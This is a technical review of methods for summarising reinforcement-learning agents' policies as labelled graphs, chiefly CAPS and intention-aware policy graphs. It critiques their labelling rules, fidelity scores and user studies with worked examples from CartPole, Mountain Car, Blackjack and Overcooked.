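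CAPS also never negates a predicate. If a predicate is rarely true, CAPS leaves it out, so "not" appears in a label only if the user wrote it into a predicate, as in "not moving". This probably makes the labels easier to read, given Booth and colleagues' finding that negation affects comprehension. But it loses some information, since "the pole is not falling left" can be the only thing that all the states in a node have in common.

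### "And" or "or"

Correlation is an odd basis for choosing between "and" and "or", because it measures whether two phrases are true together more often than expected by chance, while a reader who sees "and" wants to know how often both are true. The table compares these two measures for some invented clusters, with $\delta=0.5$.

| A true | B true | Both true | Correlation | Connective | "A and B" true of | "A or B" true of |
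|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | undefined | ? | 90% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | or | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0 | or | 81% | 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | −0.67 | or | 20% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 1 | and | 40% | 40% |

If predicates A and B are each true in 90 per cent of a cluster's states and are independent, "A and B" would be a good description, but the rule writes "A or B". Raising A to 99 per cent hardly helps, because the correlation can't exceed 0.30 even if B is never true without A. The predicates that describe a cluster best are therefore among the least likely to be joined by "and". The rule does use "and" for two predicates that are always true together, even if both are false in most of the cluster.

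"Or" is the right choice when predicates A and B are each true in 60 per cent of a cluster's states and both are true in 20 per cent. The label "A or B" is then true of every state in the cluster, but it isn't very informative, because the reader can't tell whether to expect A, B or both.

If A is true in every state, its standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. "And" is clearly better here, since "A or B" would be true whatever B was. A program that follows the pseudocode literally would probably write "or", because in Python this calculation usually gives "not a number", and a test of whether that exceeds $\delta$ comes out false. The instructions for McCalmon and colleagues' released code don't cover this case.

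Counting the states that satisfy both predicates would avoid all of these problems. The program already has this count, so it could write "and" whenever the share of such states is high enough. Terra and colleagues later took a different approach, stating only the predicates that have the same value in all of a cluster's common combinations.

### The CartPole labels

McCalmon and colleagues published labels for three CartPole nodes next to the output of the 2017 method. Each CAPS label uses "and" to join its descriptions of the pole, the cart's movement and the cart's position.

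| Pole (CAPS) | Cart's movement (CAPS) | Cart's position (CAPS) | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | Left or right | On the left or in the middle | No explanation |
| Stabilizing to the right or standing up | Right | In the middle | Pole not falling left, cart moving right and in the middle |
| Stabilizing to the left or standing up | Left | In the middle | Cart moving left |

The CAPS paper says that Hayes and Shah's 2017 method includes a predicate only if it appears in all of a node's states, and suggests that a single contrasting state may be enough to remove it. This is a little unfair, because their method can also join alternatives with "or". Some combinations of predicates can never occur in CartPole, such as a pole standing up and falling left at the same time. If the minimisation treated these combinations as non-targets, some condition would always remain, so the description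 can come out empty only if the program is allowed to treat them as targets, or if it reports only the predicates that all the states share.

The labels also suggest that the program didn't follow the printed rule. In the middle row, the 2017 method describes the cart as moving right and in the middle. If both predicates are true of every state in the node, as McCalmon and colleagues' description implies, the correlation between them is undefined, yet the CAPS label joins them with "and".

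The top row is even harder to reconcile with the rule. If the cart is moving either left or right in every state of that node, "moving left" is true exactly when "moving right" is false. Their correlations with "on the left" are therefore equal and opposite, such as 0.4 and −0.4. At most one of them can exceed a $\delta$ of zero or more, so the rule should have produced at least one "or" between movement and position. The simplest explanation is that the program joined phrases from different groups with "and" regardless of their correlation.

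That would be a better rule than the printed one. If the phrase for each of three groups is true in 90 per cent of the states, all three are true together in at least 70 per cent. But the rule hides which phrases occur together. Suppose the cart is moving right whenever it is on the left, and moving left whenever it is in the middle. The label "moving left or right, and on the left or in the middle" also covers a cart on the left that is moving left, which never happens.

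### Why the fidelity score can't check a label

The fidelity score does not depend on the labels, because a program computes it by sending each new state down the tree to its node and comparing that node's action with the agent's. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Zahavy and colleagues' graphs, whose clusters depended on hand-made features, so poor features lowered the score.

A reader can't send a state down the tree, so they look at the car, search for the label that fits, and read the action from that node's arrows. The fidelity score covers only the last of these steps. The search can fail because CAPS labels each node independently. Two cars at rest near the flag, at positions 0.45 and 0.37, could be in different nodes because their values differ, and both nodes could have the label "high up on the right slope and not moving". The graph might then have excellent fidelity even though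 the reader has to guess between two nodes with opposite actions.

A program could measure this without human participants by finding the nodes whose labels are true of each new state, predicting the action from those nodes, and counting how often the prediction is right. Shuffling the labels would sharply lower that score. McCalmon and colleagues instead tested the search with people, in the user study described in the next section.

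### Critical nodes

CAPS outlines critical nodes in red on the graph. These are the 10% of nodes with the lowest average policy entropy, a cut-off that McCalmon and colleagues call arbitrary. They adapted the idea of critical nodes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, who in 2018 defined a critical state as one whose policy entropy is below a fixed threshold.

Averaging over a node can mislead the reader when the node mixes different situations. Suppose the agent is certain to accelerate left in half of a node's states and certain to accelerate right in the other half. The policy entropy is close to 0 in every state, so the node gets a red outline, but its arrows show left and right at 50 per cent each. The reader sees an important choice that the agent seems to make at random. A few decisive states can also go unmarked if they share a node with many in which the agent has no preference.

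### Forced actions, steps to the goal and failure

Low entropy shows that the agent is confident, but the user may want to know what would happen if it did something else. To find out, Liu and colleagues place the agent in a critical node, force it to take a different action, and then let it follow its own policy. They compare the outcomes by the steps left to the goal and the probability of failure, which they also print in the nodes.

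A separate neural network with two layers of 64 neurons estimates the failure probability. It learns from about 100,000 samples of the agent's behaviour to predict, from a given state, whether the agent will fail within a set number of steps. A node's failure probability is the average of the predictions for its states.

With these additions, the graph shows what the agent does and also provides a limited test of why. If a forced action adds 30 steps or makes failure likely, the agent's choice mattered, but if it changes nothing, the red outline was misleading. However, Liu and colleagues force actions only in critical nodes. The test would miss a node where the agent sometimes takes a good action and sometimes a disastrous one, because such a node has high entropy. A supervisor probably needs the information most in those nodes.

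The failure predictor also needs 200 times as much data as the graph, which CAPS builds from fewer than 500 steps. Even that much data will contain few examples of failure if the agent rarely fails. The CartPole graph in the 2022 paper has no node for a fallen pole, because the pole never fell during the recording.

Someone also has to define failure. For tasks without a goal, Liu and colleagues count an episode as a failure if it exceeds a set length. In CartPole, where the aim is to keep the pole up as long as possible, this would count the best runs as failures. However, they let users choose their own definition of when an episode ends.

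### Reading the Mountain Car graph

Liu and colleagues suggest that users put the car in the starting node, "At the bottom and Moving right slowly", and trace its path by following the most probable actions first. The label is slightly inaccurate, because the car starts at rest and "not moving" is one of the predicates. From this node the agent accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither. The reader learns that the car rocks back and forth to build speed, but not when it accelerates left or right, which they would need to know to drive the car themselves.

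The car eventually reaches a node labelled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly", where the agent never accelerates. The node has a red outline, a failure probability of 0 per cent and 47 steps to go. McCalmon and colleagues write that momentum then carries the car to the flag.

Momentum alone can't carry the car to the flag. In this task, the hill's height is proportional to $\sin(3x)$, which is 0.44 at the far left edge and 1.00 at the flag. A coasting car can't climb higher than the point where it last stood still, so even from the left edge it would turn back at about $x = 0.15$. The agent must accelerate right again later, so a reader who concluded that the policy is "build up speed, then coast" would be wrong.

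The choice that the graph marks as critical also matters very little. Under the task's update rule, a car at −1.0 rolling left at 0.01 reaches the flag in 45 steps if it accelerates right all the way. If it coasts until it has turned round and then accelerates right, it takes 46, close to the 47 in the graph. The agent is very confident about coasting, but coasting takes about one step longer. Forcing the car to accelerate right in this node for as long as it rolls left should show this.

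### Reading the Blackjack graph

In Blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A state consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has a usable ace, meaning one that can count as 11 without taking the total over 21. The agent can hit (take another card) or stick (stop).

The graph is easy to follow, as McCalmon and colleagues describe it. In one node, the player's total is 16 or less and the agent always hits. Many arrows leave this node because the next card is random. In two other nodes, the player has less than 19 and the dealer shows a strong card (7 to 10 or an ace), and the agent usually sticks but sometimes hits. In the remaining nodes, two of which are critical, the player has a good hand and the dealer doesn't, and the agent sticks.

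Someone who knows blackjack could spot a possible fault in the policy here. With a total of 13 to 16 and no usable ace, the standard advice is to stick if the dealer shows a card from 2 to 6, because the dealer will often go over 21. An agent that always hits up to 16 ignores the dealer's card in these hands. But the label might be wrong for these hands, since it needs to be true of only a share $\beta$ of the node's states. The user could settle this by checking which action the policy takes with 15 against a 5, a test the graph helped to identify.

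The nodes in which the agent sometimes hits are harder to interpret. A PPO agent picks its actions partly by chance, so it may act differently with the same hand. It may also be following a consistent rule that depends on a distinction the labels omit. For example, a player with a 17 that includes a usable ace can take another card without any risk of going over 21, because the ace can count as 1 instead of 11, whereas a player with an ordinary 17 usually loses by taking one. If the node contains both kinds of hand, an agent that always hits with the usable ace and never without it would appear to hit only sometimes.

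The failure probabilities are above zero in every node, and Liu and colleagues concede that they don't give a clear explanation in Blackjack. Even a perfect player loses many hands, so a high probability of failure may reflect bad cards rather than a bad decision. To judge the decision, the user would have to compare the probability of losing after hitting with the probability of losing after sticking on the same hand.

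## How faithful the CAPS summaries are, and what users learned from them

McCalmon and colleagues tested the CAPS graphs by having a program compare each graph's actions with the agent's over thousands of steps, and by asking crowd workers to predict the agent's next action from the graph. In another study, Liu and colleagues asked students to rate their own confidence before and after using the graph.

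### The fidelity test

Over $N$ steps, the fidelity score is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\hat a(s_t)=a_t\}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action, $\hat a(s_t)$ is the action predicted from the node that contains $s_t$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

McCalmon and colleagues compared CAPS with Topin and Veloso's Abstract Policy Graphs and with Zahavy and colleagues' clustering. They simulated about 2,000 steps in each of five environments and averaged each method's score over ten graphs. Zahavy and colleagues' original graphs have long "skills" on their edges instead of single actions, so McCalmon and colleagues must have added the actions, presumably by counting what the agent did in each cluster.

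The scores appear only in bar charts. With PPO agents, CAPS matched or beat both baselines in four of the five environments. Topin and Veloso's method did best in the fifth, where, according to McCalmon and colleagues, the agent behaved so consistently that the method could memorise its action in each state. The 2022 paper calls this environment Gridworld, but its list of the five environments has Cliffworld instead, the name Liu and colleagues use.

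CAPS scored about as well with DQN agents as with PPO agents, and McCalmon and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on the training algorithm. Two algorithms are limited evidence for that, but the result is useful because Topin and Veloso designed their method only for deterministic policies.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the two error terms that CAPS uses to choose a tree height, the value score and the mean entropy of the cluster policy. Both fell as the graph grew. In the earlier six-step example, the value score calculated from the printed formula rose, because the formula leaves out the reward. Either this omission had less effect on real recordings or the program uses a different formula from the printed one.

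### What counts as a good score

A perfect summary of a stochastic policy can't score 100 per cent. Suppose the agent accelerates left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A graph that always predicts "left" matches the agent 60 per cent of the time, and no other rule does better. If the program instead draws its prediction from the same probabilities, it matches only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52$ per cent of the time. The highest score that any summary can expect is the average over the visited states of

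$$\max_a \pi(a|s)$$

CAPS graphs often have several actions leaving a node, but McCalmon and colleagues don't say whether their test used the most common action or drew one at random.

The same 60 per cent could come from a much worse graph. If a deterministic agent goes left in 60 per cent of a node's states and right in the rest, predicting "left" for the whole node also scores 60 per cent, but a better grouping could raise the score to 100 per cent. Printing the maximum possible score next to each actual score would distinguish the two cases. The program could easily compute this maximum from the action probabilities that a PPO network outputs.

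The percentages on the arrows also don't affect the score, at least if the test uses the most common action. An arrow marked "left, 99 per cent" gets the same score as one marked "left, 60 per cent", although a reader would draw very different conclusions from them.

Fidelity scores need a lower baseline as well as an upper limit. If an agent accelerates right on 70 per cent of its steps, a graph with a single node scores 70 per cent. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, met an extreme case when they imitated trained agents with decision trees and regression models. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, so every imitation matched it trivially, and they discounted the result. McCalmon and colleagues' two baselines are real competitors, but a one-node graph would have shown how much of each score came from clustering.

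Rare situations hardly affect the score, because the test states come from the agent's own runs. If a dangerous situation takes up 10 of 2,000 steps and the graph is wrong every time, the score drops by half a percentage point. An average over nodes would give rare situations more weight if they have their own nodes, but they may not have them with fewer than 500 recorded steps.

### Placing a new state in a cluster

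To score a new state, the program must first find its node. CAPS clusters states partly by the agent's action, so some splits in the tree may depend on the action that the program is supposed to predict. If the program uses the agent's actual action to find the node, the test is circular. For example, if an agent chose between left and right by coin flip at every step, and the tree's first split separated left from right, each node would contain only one action. The score would be 100 per cent, although nobody could predict the coin flips.

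The papers don't explain how the test handles this, and neither do the instructions that McCalmon and colleagues published with their code. The test of the baseline, Abstract Policy Graphs, probably wasn't circular. Every node in those graphs has a single action, so a circular test would have given them a perfect score in every environment. McCalmon and colleagues single out one environment where that method could memorise the agent's choices "without loss of fidelity", which suggests that it lost some fidelity in others. CAPS graphs need a different procedure for finding the node, so these results don't indicate whether the test of CAPS was circular.

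The ceiling, the average of $\max_a \pi(a|s)$, would help here too. A CAPS graph of a PPO agent could score clearly above it only if the program had access to the action.

### When the summary has to act

Fidelity scores measure agreement one step at a time, and the run always continues from the agent's actual action, even when the summary predicted a different one. Small errors can add up when someone uses the summary to predict several steps ahead, as in Topin and Veloso's multi-step predictions. If errors are independent, a summary with 95 per cent fidelity gets ten actions in a row right about 60 per cent of the time, and one with 78 per cent fidelity does so about 8 per cent of the time.

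Qian and colleagues let their imitation models control the game and measured the reward. For a DQN agent in Lunar Lander, a decision tree matched the agent's action in 78.0 per cent of states and logistic regression in 73.0 per cent. Yet the tree earned 45.6 per cent of the agent's reward, while logistic regression earned 198.4 per cent. The tree made fewer mistakes, but presumably in states where they did more harm.

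They conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the imitation is going to replace the agent, but less sense if it is meant to explain the agent, since a model that earns twice the agent's reward is clearly not doing what the agent does. Someone who studied that model to learn about this DQN agent would think the agent lands much better than it does.

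One remedy is to include the states that the summary's own mistakes lead to. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this for a decision tree that imitates an agent. The method, DAgger, collects states from both the tree's runs and the agent's, and trains the tree on the actions the agent would take in them. The same idea would work as a test for CAPS. A program could use the graph to drive the car, compute the policy's action at every step, and record the first step where it differs from the graph's.

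Something similar happens outside reinforcement learning. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) studied simulated groups of 32 language-model agents that repeatedly update their opinions on a question. He fitted small statistical models to the individual updates, then let the models generate whole runs by themselves. He scored predictions of single updates with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Unlike the fidelity score, log loss penalises a wrong percentage.

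Adding the agents' past opinions improved the prediction of single updates in 15 of 16 settings, but brought no clear improvement in forecasts of the group's average opinion. In one setting, which Itkin picked afterwards because it shows the reversal clearly, three models compared as follows (lower is better for both measures):

| Information in the model | Log loss for single updates | Error in the group's average opinion |
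|---|---|---|
| No interaction between agents | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Group average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Group average and neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

The ranking by single updates is the reverse of the ranking by whole runs. This was unusual, as knowing the neighbours' opinions helped with both in most settings. These models imitate a crowd rather than summarise a policy, so the numbers don't carry over to CAPS. But the reason that single-update and whole-run results differ does carry over, because in both cases a model fitted to recorded steps has to continue from its own output.

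### Reward from a few clusters of decisions

A fidelity score weights every step equally. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) tried to find the decisions that matter for the reward. They replaced some of the agent's choices with a default, repeating the previous action, and measured how much reward the agent still earned.

The method starts with many random runs. In some, the agent takes a default action in most states, and if the run still succeeds, the program records the states where the agent took its own action. In others, the agent takes its own action in most states, and if the run fails, the program records the states where it took the default action.

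Each state in a recorded set then gets a score based on the run's reward $R$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. States in a successful set get $R^2$, and states in a failed set get $R^2-1$. For example, a state that kept its action in a run with a reward of 0.9 gets 0.81, and one that got the default in a run with a reward of 0.1 gets −0.99. Scores far from zero therefore mark important states. The program reduces the scores of states that appear in many sets, a correction borrowed from how text search weights words.

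Principal component analysis then finds states whose scores tend to be large in the same runs. The states with the most weight in each component form a cluster. To rank the clusters, the program follows the agent's policy in one cluster at a time, uses the default everywhere else, and averages the reward.

Levin and Chockler tested the ranking by restoring the agent's decisions one cluster at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. They compared it with an earlier method that scores states individually and with a simple rule that restores the most frequently visited states first. In the Atari game Krull, one version of the clustering recovered the reward with fewer of the agent's own actions than any other method. In Bowling, one version reached 80 per cent of the original reward before the simple rule did, but the simple rule reached 95 per cent first. Clustering did best in these two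 games. In many others, it beat only one of the two alternatives.

This kind of test could check the red outlines in a CAPS graph, which depend on the agent's confidence. In the Mountain Car node where the agent confidently coasts, a reward-based test would show that a different action changes the arrival time by only about one step. But if the agent was already going to repeat its previous action, the default changes nothing, so the test makes the state look unimportant even if every other action would be disastrous.

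The clusters are also harder to describe than those in CAPS. States are grouped because they jointly affect the reward, and they may share no features that a predicate could describe. Levin and Chockler argue that a short list of important decisions gives an engineer fewer places to look for faults, but they say only a user study could fully show its value as an explanation.

### Crowd workers read the Mountain Car graph

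None of the tests described so far involves the labels. McCalmon and colleagues tested the labels with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 2022 paper gives the number of workers as 120, but the numbers in its results table add up to 163, which is also the number Liu and colleagues give.

Each worker saw a frame from a Mountain Car episode. Separate groups were given a CAPS graph, one of the two baseline graphs, or no graph. Workers with a graph first chose the node that matched the frame, and those who chose wrongly were told the right one. Workers then chose the action the agent would probably take next.

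Liu and colleagues describe fairly careful controls. They recruited only experienced workers with high approval ratings, required at least 60 seconds on the first question and 30 on the second, and paid a 50 per cent bonus for one correct answer and a 100 per cent bonus for two.

| Graph | Workers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
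| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstracts of both papers report a result of 80 per cent for CAPS against 10 per cent for the next best baseline, but those figures cover only the 20 workers in each group who took the longest. Across all workers, the result is 70 per cent against 16 per cent.

McCalmon and colleagues say that workers who took longer gave better answers, except with the Topin and Veloso graph. The share who got both questions right does rise among slower workers for CAPS, but for the Zahavy graph it falls from 16 per cent of all workers to 13 per cent of the slowest 30 and 10 per cent of the slowest 20. Selecting the slowest workers therefore widened the gap between the two methods. The difference among all workers is still far too large to be chance, and the abstracts could have reported it without the selection.

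It's much less clear why CAPS did better. Its graph had phrases in the nodes, the Zahavy graph had pictures, and the Topin and Veloso graph had neither. The three graphs also grouped the states differently, so the clusters, the words, or both may have made the difference. The words more likely caused the gap on the first question, because a worker can match "high up on the left slope" to a frame without knowing anything about the clusters. A still frame also can't show how fast the car is moving. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they added speed to the graph with words such as "slowly" and "quickly", which the baseline graphs didn't have.

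CAPS adds its labels after clustering, so it would be easy to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the clustering. McCalmon and colleagues could have added the same kind of labels to the baselines' clusters, or removed the labels from their own.

On the second question, all the workers with a graph knew the right node. Of the 46 workers with the CAPS graph, 36 found it themselves, and 32 of those chose the right action. The table implies that 8 of the other 10 did too. So most workers could read the CAPS graph's arrows once they knew where they were in it. Finding the node was harder. McCalmon and colleagues found similar results for CAPS graphs of other sizes, and the size CAPS suggests gave the best combination of comprehension and low entropy.

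The three frames limit how far these results generalize. McCalmon and colleagues chose them by hand to show clearly different situations, with the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope. The labels use the same words. A car halfway between "on the left slope" and "high up on the left slope" would have been a harder test, and so would a state whose label fits two nodes. It also isn't clear whether the correct action came from the graph or from the agent. If it came from the graph, a worker could score full marks on a graph that misdescribes the agent. In their own study, Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the action of a decision tree, and stated that they counted the tree's output as correct.

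### Why workers without a graph did worse than chance

Only one of the 33 workers without a graph chose the right action. With three possible actions, guessing should have produced about 11 correct answers, and the probability of it producing one or none is less than 1 in 30,000. These workers must have shared a wrong idea, almost certainly that the car should accelerate right, towards the flag, as McCalmon and colleagues predicted.

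If each frame went to about a third of the workers and nearly everyone answered "accelerate right", about 11 workers would have been right if that answer had been correct for even one frame. It was therefore probably wrong for all three, including the frame on the right slope. Such frames suit a study of counter-intuitive behaviour, but they make 3 per cent a misleading baseline.

McCalmon and colleagues conclude that all three graphs helped people understand the agent, because the group shown each graph did better than the group shown none. This doesn't follow for the Topin and Veloso graph, whose readers chose the right action 28 per cent of the time, slightly less than guessing would give. A confusing graph could raise scores just by making people doubt the obvious answer, "accelerate right". Someone who ruled out that action and picked between the other two at random would be right half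 the time, and readers of the Zahavy graph did no better than that, at 47 per cent. Only the CAPS result, 87 per cent, is clearly too high for such doubt to explain.

The Topin and Veloso result is also strange because each node in their published graphs shows its action, so workers who were told the right node should have been able to read off the answer. If the study used the same format, most of them evidently couldn't understand the notation.

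More frames would fix several of these problems, but human readers are expensive. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) replaces them with a language model, which reads a written explanation of an agent in Crafter, an open-world survival game, and predicts the agent's decision in a state the model hasn't seen. Unlike a fidelity score, the result depends on how the explanation is worded. The test also needs a control in which the model gets no explanation, like the group without a graph, because the model may already know how people usually play the game. That knowledge could raise its score for an ordinary agent and, as in Mountain Car, push it below chance for a surprising one.

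### Confidence before and after

Liu and colleagues designed their second study to test their additions to CAPS (the number of steps left, the failure probability and the forced actions). They sent a link to 50 students at Wake Forest University, about three quarters of whom had no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. Their tables list 44 participants for Mountain Car and 51 for Gridworld, a simpler task.

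Participants first saw a picture and a description of the task and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. They then saw the CAPS graph and answered three questions about it: how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail from the start, and what it would do in a given node. After that they could ask up to three "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the agent took a different action, and judge whether the resulting behaviour was optimal. Finally, they rated their confidence again.

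| Change in confidence | Mountain Car | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 21 | 15 |
| Stayed the same | 15 | 26 |
| Fell | 8 | 10 |

According to the abstract, 68.2 per cent of users became more confident. That would be 30 of the 44 Mountain Car participants, but the table shows 21, or 47.7 per cent. The other nine may be people who started at 3, the top of the scale, and stayed there. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument for Gridworld, where 22 of the 26 unchanged participants had started at the top, and conclude that the explanations failed to improve the confidence of only 8 per cent. People who started at the top had no room to rise, but their confidence still didn't increase. The 8 per cent also leaves out the ten people whose confidence fell.

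If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the 21 to 8 in Mountain Car would occur about 2 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 15 to 10 in Gridworld about 42 per cent of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a change in Mountain Car and almost none of a change in Gridworld.

Even in Mountain Car, the "what if" questions may not have caused the increase in self-rated understanding. Liu and colleagues describe no control group, and participants gave their first rating before seeing the graph, so the increase could have come from the graph, the questions, or just spending several minutes on the task. The wording also changed, from understanding of the environment at the start to understanding of the agent's behaviour at the end. Some of the shift may also be noise in the first rating, since a rating of 0 can only go up and a rating of 3 can only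 go down. In Mountain Car, participants' final ratings averaged between 2.4 and 2.7 wherever they had started.

A rise in confidence isn't always good, either. In Gridworld, 40 per cent of the users whose confidence fell had given the right number of steps, compared with 80 per cent of those whose confidence rose. Some of the users whose confidence fell may have realised that they had misunderstood something, and an explanation should help people who are wrong to realise it.

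The three questions about the graph are a more objective measure. In Mountain Car, 79.5 per cent of participants gave the right number of steps, and 97.7 per cent answered each of the other two questions correctly. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that CAPS improved understanding, but the answers were in the graph, so the questions mostly tested whether people could find them. Participants also answered before they asked any "what if" questions, so their scores can't show whether those helped. To test that, Liu and colleagues would have needed to ask about new situations at the end and compare the answers with those of participants who had spent the same time with the graph alone.

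## Using predicates to define the states, for single agents and teams

CAPS clusters the states first and labels them with predicates afterwards, so a label can be false of many states in its node. Using the predicates to define the states avoids this problem. A person writes the predicates, a program evaluates them on each recorded state, and all the states with the same combination of values form one abstract state. This requires no clustering algorithm, and each label is true of every state in its node. A reader can also find the right node by looking at the car and checking each predicate.

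Each added yes-or-no predicate doubles the number of possible abstract states, so ten predicates allow up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Dividing the recorded steps among more states leaves fewer steps in each, which makes each state's percentages less reliable.

### Building the graph by counting

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build policy graphs this way from recordings alone, without the agent's network, value estimates or rewards. They convert each recorded state to its combination of predicate values, then count to estimate how often each abstract state occurs ($P(s)$), how often the agent takes each action there ($P(a|s)$) and how often that action leads to each next state ($P(s'|a,s)$). If the agent passed through a node 200 times, accelerated left on 150 of those visits and reached a second node on 30 of the 150, the edge between them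 has a probability of $0.75\times0.2=0.15$. The group has released the procedure as a Python library, which Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues demonstrate in *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour*.

The main test task is Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a service counter, and only the delivery scores points. The predicates record what the agent is holding, the state of each pot, and which move would bring the agent closer to the onions, dishes, soup, pot and counter. Optional predicates record what the partner is holding and which direction the partner is in.

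Most of these predicates have more than two values, so the number of combinations grows quickly. For a kitchen with one pot, the full set in the group's 2025 paper allows $4\times4\times6^5\times4\times8$ combinations, or nearly four million. The researchers recorded at most 600,000 steps, from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. The method still works because most combinations are impossible. The kitchen has only a few tiles to stand on, and each tile fixes most of the directions.

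To check whether a graph captures the agent's behaviour, the group runs a "surrogate" agent that looks up the current abstract state in the graph and draws an action from $P(a|s)$. *Policy graphs in action* (Alvarez-Napagao, Tormos and colleagues) uses such surrogates to validate the graph's explanations. The 2024 paper compares four sets of predicates. The table shows the results for an agent trained to cooperate with an imitation of a human player, in a kitchen where the partner has to pass everything over a counter. The original pair earned 108 points on average.

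| Predicates | Uncertainty about the next action (bits) | Surrogate's reward minus the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 1.70 | −108.0 |
| Basic set and what the partner holds | 1.57 | −108.0 |
| Basic set and where the partner stands | 1.65 | +0.6 |
| All of these | 1.49 | +8.6 |

(The paper's formula subtracts in the other order, but a difference equal to the pair's whole reward makes sense only this way round.)

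With the basic set of predicates, the surrogate earned no reward. Adding a predicate for the partner's position let it earn as much as the original agent, but barely reduced the uncertainty about the agent's next action. Adding a predicate for what the partner holds reduced that uncertainty more, but didn't help the surrogate. One missing predicate can therefore ruin a graph even when all its labels are true, and the average uncertainty about actions doesn't show which predicate is missing.

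### Desires and intentions

A policy graph shows what the agent does next, but people usually explain behaviour by its purpose. For example, a cook who puts a pot on the hob will say they are making pasta, not that the pot was full and the hob was free. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add purposes to the graph by letting a person guess them.

Each guess, which they call a *desire*, consists of a set of abstract states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$. For "serve soup", $S_d$ contains the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the service counter, and $a_d$ is "interact". The *intention* $I_d(s)$ is the probability, according to the graph, that an agent now in $s$ will go on to fulfil the desire. Outside $S_d$, it is the average of the intentions in the states that may come next:

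$$I_d(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)\,I_d(s')$$

Inside $S_d$, the agent either fulfils the desire now or does something else and may come back to it later:

$$I_d(s)=P(a_d|s)+\sum_{s'}\sum_{a\neq a_d}P(s',a|s)\,I_d(s')$$

As an invented example, suppose an agent at the counter with soup serves it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise steps away. From one step away, it returns to the counter 80 per cent of the time and otherwise abandons the soup for good. The program starts with 0.9 at the counter. It passes $0.8\times0.9=0.72$ back to the state one step away, then adds $0.1\times0.72=0.072$ to the counter's total, and keeps repeating these steps. The totals settle at about 0.98 at the counter and 0.78 one step away.

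The program stops following a path once its contribution falls below a small cut-off, usually 0.0001, which limits how many steps ahead the intention covers. If each step has four equally likely outcomes, any path of seven steps falls below the cut-off. This probably explains why, in the one-pot kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had an intention above 0.5 only 15 per cent of the time. They delivered soup repeatedly, so the probability of *ever* serving another one should have been high almost all the time. The computed intention is closer to the probability of serving soon, and "soon" means fewer steps where behaviour is more random.

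### Answering "what", "why" and "how"

The user sets a commitment threshold $C$, and the program ignores any intention below it. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, shows how the program answers three questions about a single state in which the agent is holding a dish in front of a finished pot, with $C$ set to 0.5.

"What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose intention reaches the threshold. Here that is serving soup, at 0.505.

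To answer "Why do you interact?", the program compares the present intention with its expected value after the action. Interacting, which scoops up the soup, raises the intention to serve by 0.08 on average. If an action doesn't raise any intention on average, the program looks for a gamble, meaning an action with some chance of raising one. If it finds none, it labels the action unintentional.

To answer "How do you plan to serve?", the algorithm repeatedly picks the reachable next state with the highest intention. The resulting plan is to interact, move right, move down and interact again, and the intention rises from 0.82 to 0.89 to 1. This is the most favourable course of events, so a second version of the algorithm samples random continuations and also reports failures.

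The first answer from the graph, 0.505, is barely above the threshold, and the researchers worked out the reason themselves. The partner was standing near the dishes and often took one, which left it unable to cook. The researchers say the agent then often gave up serving and let the partner do it.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that an intention can be high either because the agent steadily works towards something or because the environment makes it hard to avoid. The random agent in the kitchen experiments shows the second case. It had an attributed intention less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but when it did, it was very likely to fulfil it because it was in a spot where random moves were enough. Montese's proposed remedy, still in progress, is to compute the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil it. If an agent has an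 intention of 0.5 when it could have reached 0.95, it is evidently not trying very hard, but if 0.5 is the maximum, it is doing all it can.

### Coverage and reliability

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues score a graph by two numbers. Coverage is the share of time the agent spends in states with an intention of at least $C$. Reliability is the average intention in those states:

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s),\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)\,I_d(s)}{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)}$$

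Raising $C$ lowers coverage and raises reliability. To score all the desires together, the program uses the highest intention in each state. With $C=0.5$, the best result in the 2024 paper was 77 per cent coverage and 91 per cent reliability, for a PPO agent in the two-cook kitchen with the counter. Its partner had no coverage because it was on the side without a pot or a service counter and could never fulfil any of the listed desires. A desire to put an onion on the counter would have described the partner better.

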